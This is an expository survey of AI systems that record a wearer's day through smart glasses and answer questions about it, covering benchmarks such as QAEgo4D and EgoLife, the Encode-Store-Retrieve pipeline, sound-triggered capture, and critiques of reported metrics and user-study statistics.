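# Vision-language models as personal episodic memory: recording, storing and recalling a user's past

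## The task: answering questions about a person's recorded past

A personal episodic memory system records what one person sees and hears during the day and later answers that person's questions about it. The field's stock example is "Where did I leave my keys?" Smart glasses or a head-mounted camera make the recording. The answers come from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and produces text, or from a language model working on text that a VLM generated earlier. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Bärmann and Waibel, 2022) turned answering such questions into a formal task with its own dataset, and much of the later work builds on it.

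Suppose the person wearing the glasses (the wearer) comes home at 8:12 and drops the keys into a fruit bowl on the kitchen counter. At 8:40 the wearer clears the counter and puts the bowl on top of the fridge, then spends the working day at a desk in the next room. At 18:30 the wearer wants to go out and asks where the keys are.

The system can answer only if the camera was running at both moments and pointing the right way. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021), in *Ego4D*, describe a project in which 931 people wore cameras, but battery life ruled out filming whole days. They also note that a camera at eye level misses what the hands do close to the body, while one tilted downward captures it.

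The system then has to keep some record of those moments. Dropping the keys takes perhaps two seconds, and at 8:12 nobody has asked about them. They share the scene with a kettle, a pile of post and a dog's lead. In the evening, the system has to find the right moment among more than 1,200 half-minute stretches between 8:12 and 18:30, many of which show the kitchen. The stretch at 8:12 shows the keys most clearly, but the answer it gives stopped being true at 8:40.

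### Episodic and semantic memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving separated episodic from semantic memory in a 1972 book chapter. As Renoult and Rugg recount in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, he defined episodic memory as a system for "temporally dated episodes or events, and temporal-spatial relations among these events" or, more briefly, as memory for "personally experienced unique events". Semantic memory was "the memory necessary for the use of language", a store of words, concepts and rules without a record of how the person learned them. He later widened it to general knowledge of the world. Grauman and colleagues illustrate the difference with the questions of who sat next to me on my first flight to France (episodic) and what the capital of France is (semantic).

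The keys question is episodic. A language model trained on a large part of the web can list the places where people tend to leave keys, but only a record of this wearer's morning shows the keys in the fruit bowl. A model still needs general knowledge to recognize the keys in the picture. Tulving likewise held that the two kinds of memory interact nearly all the time.

Engineers have borrowed the early part of Tulving's theory. In 1972 he called episodic memory a "more or less faithful record" of experience. By 1983 he acknowledged that much remembering is inaccurate, and he came to treat the felt experience of remembering as the main thing to explain. A store of dated descriptions fits the idea of a record fairly well, but it has no counterpart to that felt experience.

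### Lifelogging before vision-language models

A lifelog is a continuous or frequent digital record of a person's daily life. Yen, Huang and Chen (2020), in *Ten Questions in Lifelog Mining and Information Recall*, trace the idea to the Memex, a machine that Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945 as an "enlarged intimate supplement" to its owner's memory. Microsoft's SenseCam, which Shen, Dudley and Kristensson date to 2006 in *Encode-Store-Retrieve* (2023), is one of a class of wearable cameras that automatically take a picture several times a minute. At that rate, the camera will usually miss a two-second event such as the wearer dropping their keys.

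Software for searching these records developed separately. *Lifelogging As An Extreme Form of Personal Information Management* (Tran, Gurrin and Smeaton, 2024) describes MyLifeBits, which Gordon Bell introduced in the early 2000s. It applied ordinary database and text search to a lifelog through a desktop interface, and its limits became clear as lifelogs grew. Doherty and colleagues then built the first search system meant for large lifelogs, which divided the record into events and let people search by who, what, when and where. Teams now compete every year in the Lifelog Search Challenge, where a person uses search software to find a described moment under time pressure. The software ranks pictures and the person picks the right one. Few of the competing systems relied on automatic captions, because they were too often wrong.

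Ego4D supplied the video that the newer work needed. Facebook and 13 universities collected 3,670 hours of egocentric video, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, in nine countries. Participants wore the camera for one to ten hours at a time, mostly while going about their usual activities. The researchers also wrote 13 question templates covering what a person might want to look up, such as the state of an object ("did I leave the window open?"). Annotators turned these into free-form questions about particular videos and marked the part of the video that shows each answer.

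### The parts of a present-day system

A VLM can write a caption, or text description, for a half-minute clip of the morning's video, such as "I walk into the kitchen and put my keys in the fruit bowl." Many current systems save that caption with the clip's start and end times as one memory entry. The writer is the model that produces these entries, and the reader is the model that later searches them and answers the question.

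Converting video to text first gets around the limit on how much a model can take in at once, its context window, which video fills quickly. *CapMem* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen models with at most 768 frames per question. At one frame a second, that is under 13 minutes of video, whereas sixteen waking hours come to 57,600 frames. Larger windows only partly help, since models tend to overlook material in the middle of a very long input.

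Captions for a whole day can also be too long for the context window, so the system has to select which ones to use. It converts each caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and stores the embeddings in a vector database. When the wearer asks about the keys, the system embeds the question in the same way, retrieves the captions with the closest embeddings and gives them to a language model along with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Calì, Lando and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Textual Memory for Episodic Memory Video Question Answering*, used it on videos averaging about eight minutes. Their answering model received about 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 10,880 for an earlier system that passed on its entire text memory.

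### The task, stated formally

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemLife*, give a compact definition, which in slightly simplified notation runs as follows. The recording is a sequence of segments c₁, c₂, …, cₙ. Each segment cᵢ consists of video frames Fᵢ, a transcript of the speech Sᵢ, a start time sᵢ and an end time eᵢ. The writer W turns each segment into a memory entry:

mᵢ = (dᵢ, sᵢ, eᵢ), where dᵢ = W(Fᵢ, Sᵢ)

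A question q arrives at time t. The reader R may use only entries whose segments have ended by then:

answer = R(q, {mᵢ : eᵢ ≤ t})

The question is not an input to W, so the writer has to describe the kitchen at 8:12 with no indication that the keys will matter.

The time limit prevents a system from using video recorded after the question was asked. The wearer may find the keys at 18:35, for example, and video of that moment would reveal the answer. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026) therefore cuts the recording at the moment of the question. Other tests are less strict. Calì and colleagues applied a time cut-off in only one of the seven configurations they compared.

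Two older tasks look similar. In Ego4D's Natural Language Queries, the system receives a video and a question and returns a time window. For the keys, it might return 8:40:05 to 8:40:12, and the wearer would still have to watch the clip. *Grounded Question Answering in Long Egocentric Videos* (Di and Xie, 2024) shows both a time window and an answer for the question "where did I put lettuce?". The window is seconds 20 to 50, and the answer is "in the fridge".

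In ordinary video question answering, the system already has the question when it goes through the video, and it can go through the video again for the next question. Bärmann and Waibel compare this to a person who hears the question before watching a film. That person can watch for what it asks about, while someone who hears the question only afterwards has to rely on what they remember.

They built their dataset, QAEgo4D, on top of Ego4D's. The questions and the marked time windows already existed, so annotators had only to watch the relevant snippet, with five seconds added on either side, and type an answer. That meant about 20 seconds of viewing per question where the full video averaged more than eight minutes. The authors dropped questions beginning with "When", which had no well-defined answer in words. They ended up with 14,513 questions on 1,325 videos, and the most frequent answer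 is "on the table". (In the same year Datta, Dharur and colleagues (2022), in *Episodic Memory Question Answering*, published a separate task under the same name, in which an assistant builds a memory of the objects seen on a tour of a home.)

### A memory of constant size

Bärmann and Waibel also imposed a condition that many later systems have given up. In their notation a function E turns the video v into a memory e, and a function Q answers from that memory alone:

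answer = Q(e, q), where e = E(v) and |e| ∈ O(1)

The last term means the size of e stays below a fixed limit, however long the video is. They didn't specify the limit but asked researchers to report it, because a high enough limit would let a system store the whole video.

The intended device records around the clock for years. If its memory grows with the video, so do the storage it needs and the work of answering each question. A fixed limit on memory size caps both. It also rules out saving everything and looking through it only when somebody asks a question, so the system has to select what to keep as the video comes in.

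No 2022 model did well, with or without the ceiling on memory size. A program that received no video and guessed from the wording of the question matched the reference answer exactly 9.0% of the time. The best model with unrestricted access to the video reached 10.3%, and the best with a constant-size memory reached 10.5%. The ceiling did not visibly reduce accuracy, but accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

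Storage is less of a constraint when the recorded past is kept as text. Lando, Forte and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can Off-the-Shelf Multimodal Large Language Models Go*, kept captions that took up 3.57 kilobytes per minute of video. At that rate, sixteen hours a day come to about 3.4 megabytes, and a year to roughly 1.25 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. They set no limit on the size of the memory, and storage space hardly requires one.

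The work per question is harder to dismiss. Lando and colleagues gave the reader all of the text every time, which is feasible for eight minutes of video but not for a year of it. Retrieval solves most of this problem, because the reader can receive a dozen entries whether the store covers an hour or a decade. An unlimited store does make the search harder, since every new morning in the kitchen adds entries that resemble the one the wearer wants. Text-memory systems have generally kept one part of the 2022 definition, the order of events, in which the writer finishes before the question is asked.

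### Measuring success

Answer accuracy is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. Free-form answers are hard to grade because an answer can be true but unhelpful, such as "in the bowl" when someone asks where their keys are. Many tests therefore offer a choice of answers, although a real wearer would not. Di and Xie's multiple-choice version of QAEgo4D has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

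Suppose annotators have marked two half-minute segments as evidence for the keys question, at 8:12 and 8:40. The search returns five entries, including the one for 8:12 but not the one for 8:40, and the reader answers "in the fruit bowl on the counter". That answer is wrong, so the question scores zero for accuracy.

Retrieval recall is the share of the marked evidence that the search returns, here one half. Hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one returned entry overlaps the evidence, so the failed search counts as a full success. Calì and colleagues point out that hit rate can never be lower than recall. Both figures tend to rise when the search returns more entries, so comparing two systems makes sense only when they return the same number. The gap between the measures matters in practice because 34% of the questions in SuperMemory-VQA need evidence from more than one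 moment.

Recall also has a weakness, because annotators do not mark every useful entry. If the wearer fetched milk at noon and the glasses filmed the keys in the bowl on top of the fridge, the noon entry would answer the question, but retrieving it would still count as a miss if it was unmarked. Xiong and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own results. When they pooled ten people's recordings into one store, recall fell from 80.5% to 46.2%, while accuracy fell only from 56.5% to 56.2%.

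Oracle context is a test condition that removes search: the experimenter gives the reader the marked evidence directly. If the reader now correctly answers that the keys are on top of the fridge, the search was at fault. Xiong and colleagues ran this test with the source video and also with the written entries for the same moments. Using the entries shows what the writer left out, because an entry for 8:40 that says only "I tidy the kitchen" doesn't tell the reader where the keys are. Even with the source video and no search involved, their reader answered only 67.6% of the SuperMemory-VQA questions correctly.

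Answerability is whether the record contains enough evidence to answer a question. If the glasses sat on their charger all morning, no segment shows the keys, and the correct reply is that the record does not contain the answer. Alam and colleagues test this in every question by offering a correct, a vague, a wrong and an "unanswerable" option. They grade the decision to answer or abstain separately with an F1 score, which is high only when a system catches most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms. QAEgo4D does not test or reward abstaining, because its annotators could skip questions they found unanswerable and the dataset excludes the 166 that three annotators had skipped.

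A gap in the recording only at 8:40 would be more misleading. The record would show the keys going into a bowl on the counter and nothing afterwards, so a reader that correctly followed the evidence would send the wearer to the wrong place.

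## An early complete system: Encode-Store-Retrieve

Several of the text-memory systems of 2025 and 2026 follow the design of Encode-Store-Retrieve, which Shen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge first posted in August 2023. They revised it in October 2024 and presented it that month at a conference on mixed and augmented reality. The name comes from the stages into which psychologists divide remembering. *Exploring Multimodal LMMs for Online Episodic Memory Question Answering on the Edge* (Lando, Forte and Furnari, 2026) lists Encode-Store-Retrieve among the designs it builds on, and Shen's website describes it as the core technology behind the Memories.ai platform.

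### From camera to text

In the user study, participants wore a HoloLens 2, Microsoft's mixed-reality headset, whose front camera streamed video to a server. The server sampled four frames per second and gave them one at a time to a VLM, which described each in words. At that rate, a sixteen-hour day would produce 230,400 descriptions.

Shen and colleagues had reasons for working frame by frame. They judged that describing overlapping clips would be too slow for real-time use, and that the video-captioning models of the time were inaccurate. (The speed argument sits oddly with a later passage, where they propose moving the work to the cloud because the encoding doesn't have to happen in real time.)

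Encode-Store-Retrieve uses a VLM called Ego-LLaVA, a tuned version of LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant). In LLaVA, a visual encoder turns a picture into numerical features, a linear projection layer converts those features into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the text. The first stage of LLaVA's training freezes the encoder and language model and trains only the projection layer.

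LLaVA's training data had not included pictures taken from a wearer's viewpoint, and its larger versions ran slowly. Shen and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter version describe 3,000 frames sampled from Ego4D. Three assistants corrected the descriptions where the model had misidentified an object or missed a prominent one. The researchers then tuned a smaller model, built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, on the corrected pairs. They report that it learned to align image features with text features. The projection layer performs this alignment, which suggests that they left the rest of the network largely unchanged.

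The prompt for those 3,000 descriptions includes instructions to describe the overall scene, the visual elements, their arrangement, and their sizes and distances, along with a warning against fabrication. It includes no instruction to describe what the wearer is doing.

### From text to answer

The system joins the descriptions into one long text and cuts it into chunks of 1,024 tokens. Neighboring chunks overlap by 256 tokens, so a passage near a cut keeps some of its context. An OpenAI model embeds the chunks, and Chroma, an open-source vector database, stores them with their frame numbers and times.

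The rest is ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, with GPT-4 as the reader and an added instruction to reason step by step.

In symbols, let fᵢ be a frame, W the writer, E the embedding model and R the reader:

dᵢ = W(fᵢ)

k₁, …, kₘ = the overlapping chunks of the joined text d₁d₂…dₙ

C(q) = the K chunks whose embeddings E(kⱼ) lie closest to E(q)

answer = R(q, C(q))

In Encode-Store-Retrieve, the writer receives a single image instead of the video segment in the general task definition, and it gets no speech transcript. Shen and colleagues do not report K, the number of chunks passed to GPT-4.

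One question in the study was "Where did you place the TV remote?" Suppose a participant took the remote from the sofa, changed channels and left it on a shelf. Ego-LLaVA might describe the earlier frames as a hand near a black remote on a gray sofa, and the later ones as a hand near a black remote on a wooden shelf. If each description is about 150 tokens long, one chunk holds seven of them, which cover less than two seconds of video.

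When the user asks the question a week later, its embedding is close to those of both groups of chunks, since both are about a remote and a place. GPT-4 receives text from each group and has to identify which one records where the remote was put down. The correct answer is the shelf, but in the study the system sometimes gave the place where the participant had picked the remote up.

### The benchmark result

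Shen and colleagues first tested the system on the 1,854 questions in the QAEgo4D test set. They compared it with four earlier models from Bärmann and Waibel, and with versions of their own pipeline that used two other models to write the descriptions. The table also includes two results from Bärmann and Waibel that Shen and colleagues left out, one for a model that received only the question and one for HCRN, a video question-answering model with access to the whole video.

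| Model | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no video | 3.6 | 17.4 | 25.9 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 3.4 | 17.9 | 27.0 |
| Rehearsal Memory | 4.5 | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Long-term Compressive Transformer | 5.3 | 18.5 | 27.5 |
| Two-memory model (STM) | 5.8 | 17.6 | 26.2 |
| HCRN, whole video | 7.6 | 17.2 | 25.7 |
| Text memory written by Video-LLaMA | 5.8 | 19.3 | 30.7 |
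| Text memory written by untuned LLaVA | 7.4 | 36.1 | 50.7 |
| Text memory written by Ego-LLaVA | 8.3 | 42.3 | 54.7 |

The headline figure was the BLEU score of 8.3, against 3.4 to 5.8 for the earlier memory models. BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. The version used here, BLEU-4, is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

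where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the generated answer that also occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

A twenty-word translated sentence contains seventeen four-word sequences to count toward p₄, but the answer "on the table" contains none, so a perfect answer can score zero. In QAEgo4D, 11,894 of the 14,513 reference answers are one to three words long. Software can avoid this by pooling the counts over the whole test set or by replacing zeros with small numbers. The choice affects the score, and Shen and colleagues don't state which method they used.

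Shared words are also a poor guide to whether a short answer is right. If the reference for the keys question is "on the fridge", the wrong answer "on the counter" shares two of its three words with the reference, while the correct answer "on top of the refrigerator" shares only two of its five. Di and Xie dropped BLEU-4 from their tests on this dataset because the answers are short. A BLEU score of 8.3 is not the percentage of correct answers, and that percentage can't be calculated from it.

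The comparison with earlier memory models is also uneven. Those four models had to work within a memory of constant size, whereas the text store grows with the video. Shen and colleagues blame the limit for part of the older models' poor performance and argue that text is compact enough to make it unnecessary. HCRN, which had no such limit either, is a fairer opponent, and the lead over it is 0.7 points. (HCRN did have the advantage of choosing from a list of answers used in the training data.)

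The improvement is much larger on METEOR, which also counts synonyms and related word forms as matches, and on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words appear in the same order. The system achieved most of this improvement with untuned LLaVA. Tuning on the corrected descriptions added 0.9 points of BLEU and 4.0 of ROUGE. Replacing LLaVA with Video-LLaMA, whose descriptions included many invented details, lowered ROUGE by 20 points, so the quality of the descriptions mattered.

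These two scores are surprisingly high, however. Di and Xie trained a model on this dataset plus 303,000 machine-generated examples, and it reached a ROUGE of 30.4 and a METEOR of 21.5. A smaller version that received only the relevant piece of video, and so had nothing to search for, scored only slightly higher, at 30.9 and 21.9. GPT-4 had no training on the dataset's clipped answers and should normally lose points on wording. The published description of the test does not explain a ROUGE of 54.7, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

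Shen and colleagues also reported BLEU by question type, with scores from 7.4 to 9.0. These scores don't support their claim that simple questions do better than questions about the order of events, since "Where is object X before / after event Y?" scored 8.7 and "Where did I put X?" scored 8.2. Counting questions scored lowest, at 7.4, although BLEU is poorly suited to grading an answer like "two".

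### The user study

For the second test, 12 people with an average age of 27 wore the HoloLens in a furnished house. They looked at a painting, switched TV channels, cooked eggs, read a book and chose a film on a laptop. Five to seven days later, the researchers asked each participant and the system ten questions. Five were about the tasks, such as how many eggs the participant had cooked. Four were about things in the background, such as the color of the kettle beside the pan, and one asked for a detailed description of the painting.

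Participants then rated the system's answers and their own, in random order, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The system's answers averaged 4.13 and the participants' own averaged 2.46. Shen and colleagues conclude that the system outperforms human memory on real-life tasks.

The ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. Participants rated answers to questions that many of them could no longer answer, and Shen and colleagues do not describe showing them the recording or a list of correct answers first. Someone who has forgotten the kettle can only judge whether "green" sounds plausible. Randomizing the order of the answers would also have done little to hide which were the participants' own, because people tend to recognize an answer they have just given.

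The scale also gave high scores to answers that were wrong but close. In Shen and colleagues' examples, "blue" scored about 4 when the true color was green, as did a count of four when the true number was five, while "I don't know" scored 1. An average of 4.13 could therefore include many wrong answers, and a person who admitted to forgetting lost more points than a system that guessed close to the right answer.

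The delay also favored the system, since a text store loses nothing in a week. Shen and colleagues chose it because research on forgetting suggests that memory declines to its lowest level after about that long. The procedure they describe involves recording only the five scenes, so the system never had to find an object in a week of recordings. A long delay is reasonable for testing a memory aid, since people consult one when they have forgotten something, but it is a poor basis for a general comparison with human recall. The study also did not compare the system with ordinary aids such as notes or photographs.

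Shen and colleagues report inconsistent results for a Friedman test, which compares rankings given by the same people. They give a chi-squared of 37.928 and p = 0.0009 with one degree of freedom, but that chi-squared corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0000000007, and a p-value of 0.0009 corresponds to a chi-squared of about 11.

For two conditions, the Friedman statistic reduces to

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

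where a is the number of participants who rated the system higher and b the number who rated themselves higher. If all 12 favored the system, the result would be 12, so 12 participants cannot produce 37.9. The researchers probably counted each of the 120 pairs of answers (12 people times ten questions) as a separate case, even though ten ratings from one person are not independent. The reported p-value is what the test gives when 11 participants favor the system and one is tied, so the two figures may come from different analyses. On either calculation, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap in ratings. The bigger doubt is over what the ratings measure.

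Participants also asked the system open-ended questions and rated the answers 3.97 on average. Many wanted a film or book recommendation, and they usually gave a 5 to replies such as a suggestion to watch *The Godfather*. GPT-4 could have made that suggestion without a record of the participant's week.

In the closing survey, participants generally found the system valuable and accurate. They could imagine using it in lectures, meetings and biomedical experiments, or when exploring somewhere new. But they expected to feel awkward wearing the camera and were uneasy about other people recording them. They also worried about what a security breach could expose and whether relying on the system would worsen their own memory. They wanted an indicator to alert others that the system was running, but also a device as inconspicuous as possible, and it is hard to provide both. On privacy, Shen and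 colleagues argue that personal details are easier to remove from text than from video.

### What separate frames leave out

The system had trouble counting eggs and vases. Shen and colleagues attribute counting errors to image resolution that was too low for the model to count objects accurately. This is plausible for the vases, which stood on one table and could all appear in one frame.

Eggs are harder to count because a cook may crack them one at a time, so there may be no frame that shows them all. The descriptions might mention an egg in the hand, two in the pan, and then another in the hand, with nothing to show which are the same egg, so GPT-4 has to infer the total. Shen and colleagues come close to this explanation when they discuss limitations, listing the cooking question among those that suffer because the system ignores connections between frames.

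They give the same reason for the mistakes about the remote. A still picture of a hand around a remote on a shelf looks much the same whether the hand is putting the remote down or picking it up. The frames before and after would show the difference. At four frames a second, the recording would often include them, but Ego-LLaVA describes each frame without access to the others. GPT-4 could sometimes reconstruct the action from neighboring descriptions in a chunk if they mentioned both the hand and the remote, but the prompt used to create the training descriptions did little to encourage mentioning both.

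In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) measured how much information a single frame leaves out. They collected videos of opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door or taking and putting down a laptop, and trained simple classifiers to tell them apart using features from an image model. A single frame from the beginning or end did fairly well, because it often shows the object's state before or after the action. A sequence of frames did far better, and accuracy kept improving up to about 16 frames. Averaging the frames' features, which discards their order, was noticeably less accurate than keeping them in sequence. The experiment did not involve written descriptions, so it does not show how much of the information in the frames a VLM would put into words.

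Later systems give the captioning model video clips. Calì and colleagues keep nearly all of the 2023 design, including the chunks, embeddings and search, but generate one caption for every 15 seconds of video. Lando and colleagues use clips of the same length but drop the search. They prompt the model for a first-person account that prioritizes actions, and include examples of questions people are likely to ask. On the multiple-choice version of QAEgo4D, where guessing scores 25%, their system answered 51.8% of questions correctly on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Calì and colleagues reached 56.4% using a cloud model to answer the questions from the captions. Liang and colleagues added a step that uses captions to find a moment and then checks selected frames from the original video, which raised accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points on their own benchmark.

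A clip contains the order of events, but the model may not use it. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, 2025) tested whether VLMs could tell if a short video was playing forward or backward. Most performed close to chance, and even the best did far worse than people on manual actions such as dividing or assembling something.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) traces the problem through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A simple classifier using the visual encoder's output identified a video's playback direction 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 66 to 68% in the early layers of the language model and 51 to 53% in the late layers, which determine its output words. The model also described reversed videos as if they were playing forward. Calì and Lando used the newer Qwen3-VL, which may do better. A writer with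 the older model's weakness could receive the full clip of a remote being placed on a shelf and still record that the wearer picked it up.

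## Recording the day and describing it in words

A memory system loses some moments because they are never recorded, and more when it describes the video in words. Glasses cannot yet run a camera all day, so movements often go unrecorded. Even when the video shows a whole movement, the caption can get the direction of the hand wrong.

### What the glasses record

Research glasses collect much more than video. Alam and colleagues used Meta's Aria glasses, which have a color camera, two grayscale cameras for tracking position, cameras pointed at the eyes, seven microphone channels, a magnetometer, a barometer and motion sensors that take up to 1,000 readings a second. They used the raw data to calculate where the wearer was looking, the wearer's path and a 3D map of the rooms.

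In the keys example, video shows the bowl going on top of the fridge. Recorded audio would help if a housemate had moved the bowl and mentioned it. Gaze data would show whether the wearer looked at the bowl or the kettle. Motion data would show whether they were walking or standing still. The position track would show that this happened in the kitchen, even if the camera caught only a close-up of hands.

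*EgoLife* directly compares sound and pictures as sources for captions. Yang, Liu and colleagues recorded six people who wore Aria glasses while living together for a week. Their captioning model, EgoGPT, described the recordings from sound alone, from pictures alone and from both. Each set of captions then served as the memory for answering 500 multiple-choice questions about one participant's week, part of a test called EgoLifeQA. Sound alone gave 28.1% correct answers, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Pictures alone gave 33.6%, and the two together gave 36.0%. Adding sound to pictures thus gained 12 correct answers, which is weak evidence that it helps, though sound may be decisive in single cases. Alam and colleagues describe a case in which the hiss of a pressure cooker locates an event before the picture confirms it.

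They also released gaze, motion and position data with their videos. But the systems they tested worked from frames, transcripts and text extracted from the video, so the results don't show what the other sensors would add to an answer. Few consumer glasses could supply all of this data. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve recent products, and the public specifications of only three include any sensing of the 3D surroundings.

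### Battery and heat

Most of these products have a battery of 200 to 300 milliampere-hours, which Yuan and colleagues put at less than a twentieth of a typical phone's. A 250 milliampere-hour battery at the usual 3.8 volts or so holds just under one watt-hour. Paruchuri, Hersek and colleagues (2025) estimate in *EgoTrigger* that streaming high-resolution video continuously takes 770 milliwatts, which would empty that battery in about an hour and a quarter with nothing else running.

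Some manufacturers add a second, low-power chip that monitors motion and wake words while the main processor sleeps. Computationally demanding models generally run in the cloud, although sending video uses power too. Charging cases let the wearer recharge the glasses during the day, but the glasses can't record while they are in the case.

Heat also limits a device worn against the face. Aria glasses switch themselves off when they overheat, and Alam and colleagues had staff check the temperature during sessions. Participants recorded for 30 to 45 minutes, took a break and changed to another pair. In EgoLife, storage ran out first. Staff collected the glasses every three hours and spent about an hour copying and clearing the recordings, while participants stayed in their rooms. The week yielded 44.3 hours of usable video per person, a little over six hours a day.

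### Letting sound switch on the camera

A microphone uses far less power than a camera, so EgoTrigger, a system developed by Paruchuri and colleagues, keeps the microphone on and starts the camera only when it detects the sound of someone handling an object, such as opening a drawer.

Every two seconds, a small audio model called YAMNet turns four seconds of sound into 1,024 numbers. A short added network converts these into a probability p that the sound comes from such an interaction. In the simpler version, the camera films for one second whenever p reaches a set threshold. In the other, the camera starts filming when p reaches 0.8 and stops when p drops below 0.7, so that small fluctuations don't keep switching it on and off.

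Paruchuri and colleagues simulated this on existing videos by blacking out every frame the camera would have missed. They then had Gemini 1.5 Pro answer questions about what remained. They used a new set of 340 questions, HME-QA, and the 1,071 QAEgo4D test questions whose videos have sound.

| Capture method | HME-QA: frames saved | HME-QA: accuracy | QAEgo4D: frames saved | QAEgo4D: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
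| Continuous | 0% | 77.3% | 0% | 41.1% |
| Sound, one second per trigger | 54.4% | 75.7% | 54.3% | 40.1% |
| Sound, on and off thresholds | 27.9% | 74.7% | 23.2% | 39.2% |
| Fixed timer | 79.5% | 71.9% | 79.4% | 34.6% |

The one-second version dropped more than half the frames and scored 1.0 to 1.6 points lower. The two-threshold version kept more frames but scored lower still, which suggests that differences of about a point are mostly noise.

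It is less clear that using sound to decide when to film helps. The camera checks for a trigger every two seconds and films for one second each time, so it can run at most half the time. It ran about 46% of the time, so the trigger must have fired at roughly nine checks in ten. A timer that filmed every other second would have saved nearly as much, but Paruchuri and colleagues did not test one. The timer they did test kept only a fifth of the frames, so its lower scores don't show that sound is a better way to choose moments.

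The simulation also had an advantage that a live device would lack. The paper defines the filmed second as the first second of the four-second sound window. A finished recording already contains the whole window, but live glasses would not have it until three seconds after the filmed second ended, and a brief action such as dropping keys into a bowl would be over by then.

The grading may also hide some losses, because Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the answers as well, using the same blacked-out video. If the trigger caught the keys landing in the bowl at 8:12 but missed the bowl's move to the fridge at 8:40, the video would show no sign of the move, and the judge could accept "on the counter" as correct.

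Power use fell by less than the number of frames did. On a prototype built from a Raspberry Pi 5 (a small hobbyist computer), a USB camera and a microphone, average power draw fell 17%, from 4.97 to 4.11 watts. The computer alone draws 2.2 watts when idle. Paruchuri and colleagues expect a similar relative saving on real glasses, but could not measure it because those devices are too closed. If they are right, battery life would increase from an hour and a quarter to an hour and a half.

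In five full-length videos, the trigger fired wrongly 2.4 times a minute. Background noise is a bigger problem. The classifier's F1 score fell from 0.86 on clean sound to 0.59 under heavy white noise. Some actions also make no sound for the microphone to detect, such as slipping a passport into a coat pocket or reading a street sign.

### From a clip to a caption

EgoGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model, processes 30 seconds of video at a time, using one frame per second and the sound. Its image processing comes from LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of the LLaVA model in Encode-Store-Retrieve. To process sound, Yang and colleagues added the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. They also added a projection module, similar to the one for images, and trained it on audiobook recordings.

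They then tuned the model on EgoIT-99K, about 99,000 captions, questions and answers that they derived from the annotations of nine older egocentric datasets. It covers 43 hours of footage in 1,529 videos, 686 of which they used with sound. One resulting caption describes the wearer looking up from a phone at a housemate, Jake, who mentions a stopwatch. It then lists the boxes and stationery on the table and the whiteboard in the room.

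Other systems use different clip lengths. *EgoCITE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) captions 15 seconds at a time, while Alam and colleagues caption two-minute chunks and supply the earlier captions as context. At one frame a second, a two-second event such as dropping a set of keys appears in about two frames at either length. But it shares the caption with 13 seconds of other activity in a 15-second clip, and with almost two minutes of it in a two-minute chunk. A longer window is more likely to include both the wearer picking something up and putting it down.

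Captioning systems add speech at different stages. EgoGPT takes the sound directly as input. Alam and colleagues transcribed the sound with WhisperX, which attaches precise times to the words, and gave the captioning model the transcript along with the video. Zhang and colleagues caption the pictures alone, then match the transcript to the captions by time. When they tried giving the model the pictures and transcript together, it invented objects and actions and mixed people up. They suspect that models give text more weight than pictures. If so, a model might describe keys on an empty counter because a housemate asked about them.

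They give no figures for this. It also does not conflict with EgoGPT's better score from sound and pictures combined, because Yang and colleagues did not try captioning the two separately and merging the results.

### Learning who is who

A description like "A woman hands me the scissors" is little help to a wearer who wants to know who had them. Yang and colleagues taught EgoGPT the housemates' names by training it further on the first day of the recorded week. Accuracy rose from 29.6% to 33.6% on questions about relationships between people. It also rose by four percentage points on questions about objects, so the model may have learned about the house as well as the people in it.

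Yang and colleagues report that EgoGPT overfits to the first day and misidentifies people later, perhaps because they change their clothes. It also cannot name a visitor who first arrives on the third day, and every new household would need its own labeled training day.

A written list of people is easier to update. Alam and colleagues give their captioning model a list with a pseudonym and description for each person, and the system adds newcomers as they appear. Zhang and colleagues wrote such lists by hand for every recording scene, describing Katrina, for example, by her long pink hair, white short-sleeve shirt and yellow shoes. They had to rely on clothes and hair because faces are blurred in the public version of EgoLife.

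The record also needs to identify who is speaking. For the EgoLife transcripts, Yang and colleagues merged the sound from all six pairs of glasses and used software to separate the speakers. Reviewers then corrected the result and produced a transcript for each participant containing only the speech that person could hear. Someone wearing a single pair of glasses at home has only one recording and no reviewers to correct the transcript.

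None of these systems keeps a comparable register of objects. Captions may mention a mug at breakfast and a mug at noon without indicating whether it is the same mug. Alam and colleagues found that this ambiguity caused counting failures, like the one with the eggs in Encode-Store-Retrieve.

### How errors get into the record

Yang and colleagues captioned one breakfast clip with both EgoGPT and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In EgoGPT's caption, the wearer puts down the chopsticks, stirs bread in a bowl with a spoon and then drinks some milk. In Gemini's, the wearer uses chopsticks to break up "a yellowish chunk" before drinking. At least one caption therefore names an object the wearer wasn't holding at that moment. A remark on memory training comes from the wearer in EgoGPT's caption and from somebody else at the table in Gemini's, so at least one caption also has the wrong speaker.

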